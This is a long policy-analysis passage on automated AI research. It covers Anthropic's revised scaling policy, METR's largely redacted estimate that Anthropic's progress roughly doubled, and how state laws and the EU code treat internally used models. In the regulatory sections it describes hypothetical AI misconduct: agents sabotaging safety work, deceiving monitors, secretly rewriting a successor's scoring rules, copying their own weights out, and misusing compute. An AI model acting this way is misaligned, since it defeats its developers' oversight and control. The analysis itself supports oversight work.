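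Mowshowitz points out that none of these covers what he considers the most likely case, a close competitor with worse safeguards. If Anthropic and a rival with poor security both doubled their rate of progress in the same month, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it wouldn't be clearly ahead, its competitors wouldn't all be safe, and there would be nothing better to copy. The policy does say that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other situations. If it carried on partly because the rival was worse, it would have to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that comparison played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to explicitly approve it. These conditions are useful, but they govern how Anthropic explains its decision more than what it decides.

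To apply the first two promises, Anthropic would also need to know how far its competitors had automated their research and how well they protected it, which companies try to keep secret from one another. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information. Neither promise requires a delay without "clear" or "strong" evidence, so uncertainty favours continuing.

### The dropped promise to pause

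Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 protection and the required security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause the training of any new model that was at least as capable, and as a last resort it would delete the existing model's weights. It also promised to rehearse a pause so staff would know what to do.

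Version 3.0 contained no such commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz calls the change a broken promise that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He complains that the new policy sets no conditions Anthropic must meet before releasing a model, and that the company itself decides whether its arguments are strong. He also notes that the policy drops the rehearsals, and worries that Anthropic will find it hard to carry out a pause if it has stopped preparing for one.

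Anthropic's commitment had an exception from the start, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. From version 2 onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. The commitment was in the opening sentence, but the exception was in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and says the company is responsible for that.

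He doesn't regret the change, though. He says that when he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, their main purposes were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. He also doubts that a pause by one company would alarm anybody, because there may be a long period in which nobody can show either that the models are safe or that they are dangerous. A company that stopped during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that stopping alone could be the best way to raise the alarm in some circumstances, but he doesn't want Anthropic to be bound to do it.

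Williams and Freund also argue that staff have a reason to decide they haven't crossed a threshold when crossing it could force their company to stop, and that they can be more candid when less is at stake. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive, concluding that openly admitting the limits is better than making a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the risk reports.

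The collective-action argument is a good reason not to promise a pause of several years, but a weaker reason not to promise any pause. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 needed no agreement from its competitors, and the company still released Astra in early September. The argument also does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the affirmative case. Anthropic could write that document whatever its competitors did, and doing so would take far fewer resources than defending against state hackers. The company still produces something similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. But the old policy required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, whereas now the company can report that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

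Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They also argue that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since proposed principles for such legislation.

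## An outside assessment of Anthropic's threshold

Only Anthropic's private records can show whether AI has doubled the company's rate of progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has now seen many of those records. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly Anthropic's threshold for automated research. But Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the published version of METR's assessment, and the remaining evidence is consistent with a rate above or below the threshold.

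### The staff survey in the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the evidence was private, including internal tests of research skill, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

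METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. It thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that matters more when few people reply.

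METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, even though a model can greatly accelerate research long before it can do all of it. Every respondent to a survey could say that the model cannot replace a researcher, even while the company's pace of research doubled.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests since the model's release and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field, neither of which came from Anthropic's report. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence that could give earlier warning.

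### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR based its next assessment on much more than a survey. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings by the news site Bot Mutiny.

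The data METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the dates when most employees could start using them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, counts these dates among the most useful facts in the assessment, because a model can help build its successor while the public still has only the previous generation. METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

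On 15 October, while this work was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it.

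METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also depends on companies to give it access for this kind of assessment, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access in future.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text without METR's consent. In return, METR could disclose any such removal and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and opens with the disclosure that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help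 its competitors move faster.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers therefore got some information about how fast capabilities were improving, but couldn't tell whether safety research was getting the resources to keep up.

### How the index works

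METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. The method resembles the marking of an exam whose questions differ in difficulty. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and each model an ability, *C*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

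where *a* describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together, and the abilities become the index.

This allows comparison between models that took different tests, but the comparison is less reliable near the top of a test. If *a* is 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% each represent about one unit of ability. A few lucky or wrongly marked answers near the top can therefore look like a large improvement. METR warns that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum.

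METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader's reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. The earlier trend must then have been about 15 points a year, so at the recent rate Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

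The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

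METR combined these results with the evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

### A lasting change or a single jump

Part of the disagreement is about the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9.

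A mixture of the two is still possible. When dprkay replotted METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. That would be a real acceleration, but clearly less than a doubling. A few more generations of models would help distinguish the two accounts, since a single jump matters less as the line gets longer.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

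METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the reasons for the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. In informal Slack polls, the average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made staff about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of the February survey.

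A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, shows how. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the point that algorithms alone would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, and computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain then needs

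2² to 3², or four to nine times

as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. This is close to what staff reported in the polls, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, so the match is only mild support for either number.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar model to argue that METR attributes too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The version of the model he adopts gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour produces 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

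METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because companies also use a lot of computing power on experiments that never become part of a finished model. But Tadepalli's argument depends on Anthropic having expanded its research computing in this way. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the opposite view, that labour has accelerated but growth in computing power has not. If Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power because AI had made them faster, one could also argue that AI is still the underlying cause. That position is reasonable for predicting the future pace, but less so for deciding whether to restrict models or computing power.

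### Why the estimate cannot settle the threshold

Part of Anthropic's test compares current progress with the fastest pace the company has sustained without much help from AI. The central estimate of 1.9 is just under the required factor of 2, but the interval extends well to both sides. Treating the interval as a rough bell curve gives about even odds that the true ratio is above 2. METR's alternative analyses widen the range further but don't establish which of them is right.

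Lowering the baseline by a little over 5% would also change the result from just under a doubling to a doubling. METR's figures imply that the index previously rose by about 15.3 points a year. If it now rises by 29 points a year, an earlier pace of 14.5 points or less would mean that progress had doubled.

The baseline could reasonably be higher or lower. METR notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. If the company's fastest sustained pace without AI had been 18 points a year, for example, the ratio would be only 1.6. But Anthropic had a coding agent from February 2025, so AI was already helping for part of the baseline period. If that help had raised the earlier pace by 10%, the pace without it would have been 13.9 points a year, and the ratio would be 2.1.

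The baseline period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, including Epoch's own index, and reasoning models seemed to be the reason. A baseline that starts after this change might show faster progress and make the recent acceleration look smaller. But someone who regards reasoning models as a one-off discovery might want to exclude their effect from the normal pace.

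Anthropic must also compare its progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. Here METR's two central estimates, taken together, fall further below the threshold than the 1.9 suggests. Set the old pace at 1 and the new one at 1.9, so that the acceleration is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of it, the remaining 0.18 would have happened anyway, and progress without AI would have run at 1.18. AI has then multiplied the pace by

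1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6.

With AI's share fixed at 80%, the measured pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to pass this part of the test. With Tadepalli's lower share, the multiple is closer to 1.3. Both figures depend on AI's share, which METR called substantially uncertain. But they show that evidence that the pace has doubled can fall well short of showing that it is twice what it would be without AI.

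### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published its own assessment in its next risk report on 14 August, two days after METR's staff started work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the finding most relevant to the threshold: AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company did not believe it was yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described the company as noticeably less confident in that rating, because the best tests of research tasks had saturated.

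The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite about the factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

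METR's criticism is fair. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had a reason for placing itself below the threshold. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and no method discussed here can measure the rate of progress that precisely. A reader of the public version would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off, when Anthropic privately thought it might already have been crossed.

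In a separate review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, although it thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning that should come before models become dangerous. Anthropic could therefore have disclosed how close it was to the threshold without admitting that its models were dangerous.

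Anthropic didn't have to publish such a detailed report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with voluntarily revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming. Anthropic also let METR see the private version and publish an unfavourable comparison. Otherwise, nobody outside the company would have known that the two versions differed on this point.

### From "may imminently meet" to a declaration

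In early November, Anthropic told potential investors in the registration document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This warning was much clearer than the one in the August report. A company that misleads investors in such a document can face legal claims, which may have encouraged Anthropic to mention a possibility it had previously kept to the private version.

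Cotra went further on 6 November, concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The argument relies on METR's overall judgement of about twofold progress, most of it due to AI, and on the policy's wording, which requires only that AI *plausibly* account for a substantial part of the doubling. It is strongest if one trusts the redacted evidence, which METR found more informative than the index, and weaker on the published figures alone, because the result changes easily with the baseline.

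Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, helps decide such questions as the company's responsible scaling officer. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In mid-November, Anthropic made the forecast-based declaration that Zinner reports.

That declaration settled whether the stronger requirements applied, including mandatory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, but left open whether Cotra was right about the models Anthropic already had. Anthropic went from "not yet" in August to a declaration in November, and the public cannot tell how much of that change came from faster research and how much from a new forecast.

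### What readers could check

METR's graph includes several unreleased models under labels such as "Model 4", which let dprkay remove trend lines, leave out some models and try other slopes. Outsiders can also run benchmarks on the models Anthropic has released, but they cannot check the scores of the unreleased ones. Those scores are much of the reason the acceleration looks lasting.

A table in METR's assessment lists evidence that METR saw but could not describe in public, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers where this evidence mattered to its conclusions, but not what it showed. It says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz thinks the published figures are only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger.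 He may be right, though METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly convincing, because a detailed account of what made its research faster could help competitors speed up too. That is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't explain why nobody besides METR should see it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, made this point after Anthropic declined to give him the full text. His letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asks the company for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena the full report too.

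Legislators could use the full text to judge whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, but few could reanalyse the data. A second team of evaluators with the same access could do that without Anthropic having to publish anything more. If the team reached a similar estimate without seeing METR's, readers would have more reason to trust both.

### Whether a concrete line can track the danger

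Better access would not settle whether a doubling is the right thing to measure. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for a survey published in 2026, and 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that researchers in the survey doubted whether anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared intelligence explosion.

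Outsiders can calculate the capabilities index, at least for public models, but it mainly covers tasks with clear answers. A company could raise its score by training for such tasks without getting any closer to automating research. Once models saturate the benchmarks, research could also accelerate sharply while the index barely moved. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the acceleration significant but is unsure how well the findings apply to more complex work.

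To track the real danger more closely, Anthropic also requires that the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration, which is harder to verify than a doubling. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's results show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The results also count against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large gain, since the pace has already roughly doubled. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and he thinks the evidence for self-sustaining acceleration could "still go either way".

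Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The public therefore knows least about the part of the test meant to distinguish a runaway process from one that is only faster. Even if the gains never compound, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and he doesn't think people could cope with that.

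## What the laws require

Anthropic decided what METR could see and how much of it the public could read. Three US states have passed laws that entitle their governments to some information about models a company uses only internally. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws limits automated research or requires a company to report how fast its research is going. The European Union's voluntary code of practice covers AI used to build AI more directly, though mostly when a model goes on sale.

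### Which companies and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

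Because of the revenue limit, a company that sold nothing and used all its models to build better ones could raise billions of dollars from investors and still not count as large. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about its internal use of its models. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

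All three laws address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

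Automated AI research is not on that list. A model that doubled a company's rate of progress would matter under these laws only if it could foreseeably lead to one of the listed incidents. The closest fit is evading control, a risk that a research agent with unwanted goals could plausibly pose. The list is less suited to slower dangers, such as small flaws accumulating over several generations of models or AI progress moving faster than testing, because there may be no single incident to identify until very late.

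### California's rules on internal use

Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Internal use is therefore not deployment and does not require a public transparency report, which summarises a model's risk assessments and describes its intended uses. The report is due only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model.

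Other duties apply even to models that a company never releases. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased model weights.

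The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The office has no express power to demand the full assessment. A company that hasn't made an assessment has nothing to summarise, although it would then probably be breaking its own framework.

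Finally, developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident on the list involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This category suits automated research best because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. An agent that secretly rewrote its successor's scoring rules might qualify, if the developer discovered it. If nobody was injured, a break-in like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 would qualify only if the agents had also deceived the company and raised the catastrophic risk.

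SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who approves changes to a training recipe may not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act therefore has nearly the same provisions on internal use, with summaries going to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

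The differences mostly favour the regulator. A company that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, while California provides for this only for incident reports and reports from employees. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for each later one.

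New York also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Because this covers development, it applies before any release. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the state learns who is building such models but not how. The office's power to make rules may matter more. It may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and could perhaps ask companies how much of their research is done by AI systems.

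Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. California's final law has no audit requirement. An earlier version of the bill required yearly audits starting in 2030, so that the young auditing industry had time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

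The auditor must get access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so they could face the same difficulty as readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic. The audit is about compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed its procedure for internal use without judging whether the procedure was any good.

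SB 315 sets the same fines as New York's law and the same 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. It also requires summaries on internal use. That duty has no start date of its own, so it presumably begins on 1 January 2027, a year before the duty to publish a framework. Like California's SB 53, the Act requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an advance on California. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

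### Rules that companies write for themselves

All three state laws mainly require a company to follow a framework that it wrote itself. The laws list the topics the framework must cover, but the company chooses the thresholds, the safeguards and who decides. A framework with no threshold for automated research, like Meta's from February 2025, would not be unlawful for that reason.

These laws can still turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. If a company's framework said it would halt development at a certain level of self-improvement and the company carried on, California's attorney general could sue. But it may be unclear which promises count. OpenAI, for example, addresses its legal obligations in its Frontier Governance Framework, but its promise to halt development appears in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. A state could argue that both documents meet SB 53's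 definition of a framework, which is "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI could reply that it wrote only one of them to comply with the law.

A company may also change its framework at any time without official approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer could therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did with its own policy in February 2026, as long as it did so before the promise applied.

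The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a $3 million penalty is 0.6%. A company that expected a month's delay to cost more than the penalty would have little financial reason to keep its promise, though it might well care about being sued.

The laws also bar companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks. This might deter a company from hiding a dangerous model, but it would be harder to apply to claims about the pace of research. For instance, Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress, which is not directly a claim about catastrophic risk. The laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

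### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how a provider can meet them. The code is voluntary, as CSET notes, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

Two of its measures refer directly to AI that helps build AI. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send a report to the European AI Office, which supervises these rules. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must also describe in general terms how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how more advanced models may differ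 from the current ones. No US state requires either description. The AI Office must receive the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

The code also requires signatories to explain changes that affect risk more widely, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. A company must reassess its whole safety framework if it expects that a material change in how it develops models will make the risk unacceptable. Moving from research led by people to research led by AI agents could be such a change.

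According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, signatories must always manage four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the company must define measurable levels based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. Those estimates could indirectly reveal an acceleration, because the dates would move closer, although the company chooses the levels.

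Under the European Commission's code, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model, even internally, only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is the code's strongest requirement, and it is closer to a duty to stop than anything in the state laws. However, the signatory makes that determination itself, and the code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market or when there is reason to think an earlier assessment no longer holds. Until then, lighter tests are enough, at points the signatory sets according to time, computing power, the number of users or similar measures. A signatory could choose to test a model before it does any research, but the code doesn't require this.

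### A model kept inside for six months

Suppose a large developer finishes a model on 1 February 2028, when all these rules will be in force. It never releases the model but uses it for six months to write training data, run experiments and grade answers for a successor, which it releases on 1 August.

| Rules | During the six months | When the successor comes out | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Public transparency report on the successor | Nothing further on the first model unless internal use continues |
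| New York | The same, to the office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | The same |
| Illinois | The same, to the state's emergency management agency | The same | Redacted report from the yearly audit |
| EU code | Lighter tests inside the company; perhaps an updated report on a model already on sale | Report on the successor to the AI Office | Further reports on the successor |

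On the default schedule, each state would receive two summaries, one around May and one around August. If the company had chosen a longer schedule, California might not get its first summary until after the successor was finished. The summaries would cover catastrophic risk, and would have to mention that the model was training its successor only if the company's assessment treated this as part of the risk. The public would see nothing about the first model. The successor's transparency report would have to cover the successor's risks, but would not have to name the model that helped build it.

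In Europe, the AI Office might learn of the plan earlier through the report on a model the company already sells. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will go on sale within a month. Otherwise the office would learn about the first model's role from the successor's report, which must describe how the company developed the successor. With the office's agreement, the company could deliver that part up to 15 business days after the release, when the research would already be over.

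An incident could reveal the first model sooner. If the company discovered on 10 April that the model had deceived its monitors in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk, it would have until 13 April to tell New York and Illinois, and until 25 April to tell California. The European code sets a five-day reporting limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. A break-in like OpenAI's would fit that category more easily than any on California's list of incidents.

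Bodkin and colleagues argue that rules triggered by public deployment miss the risks of automated research, which begin with internal use. They are right about transparency reports and the timing of Europe's full assessment. But the state laws do apply to internal use, so the gap is mainly in what governments learn. A state official could read both summaries in the example without finding out how much of the research the model had done, whether anyone understood its work, or how much sooner the successor had arrived. None of these rules makes a company wait before using a new model for research, although some recent proposals would.

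### The missing federal law

Congress had passed no comparable law when Illinois acted. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass one because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. Federal bills are now pending, and Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. The existing federal guidance closest to the subject is US banking regulators' guidance on managing the risks of models. Bodkin and colleagues note that the regulators revised it in 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

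The state laws partly anticipate a federal law. California and New York can let a developer follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of their own, but the state duties on internal use would still apply. Illinois's SB 315 lets federal rules replace the whole Act, but only if they also require independent audits at least as strict as its own. These conditions apply only if Congress does not override the state laws. California's SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal statute that overrode the state laws but covered only released models could end the quarterly summaries on internal use without replacing them.

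## Proposals for overseeing a system that changes itself or its successor

The state laws and the European code give governments some information about a company's models, but they don't require anyone to understand or approve a change that an AI system makes to its successor. Researchers have proposed several ways to fill that gap, and most aim for the explicit human approval that the Beijing red line called for. The proposals differ on how much of the checking a company can do itself rather than leave to outsiders.

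### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues published their four safeguards in April 2025, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. Clymer's co-authors came from Chinese institutions, such as Fudan and Tsinghua universities, as well as Western ones. The deadline for each safeguard is a stage of automation, because nobody could give a date.

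| What developers should do | By the time that | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models | Agents do most internal research and engineering | Agents with unwanted goals sabotage safety work |
| Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Agents do most internal research and engineering | Agents run unauthorised work on the company's own machines |
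| Quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research | Agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Governments and safety teams fall behind |
| Protect critical software from theft by people or by AI systems | Agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Dangerous systems spread, and keep improving afterwards |

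By the paper's definition, agents do most of the research once a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its researchers and software engineers. If agents make the staff *g* times as productive, giving them up costs a share of output equal to

1 − 1/*g*.

Laying off half the staff would reduce output by about half, so the company passes the threshold when *g* exceeds 2. The median respondent in Anthropic's March 2026 poll estimated *g* at about 4, which would mean a 75% loss of output without AI. Staff polls are weak evidence, but these respondents would have to be overestimating by a factor of two for Anthropic to be below the threshold. Anthropic therefore probably already needs the safeguards on understanding and on computing power.

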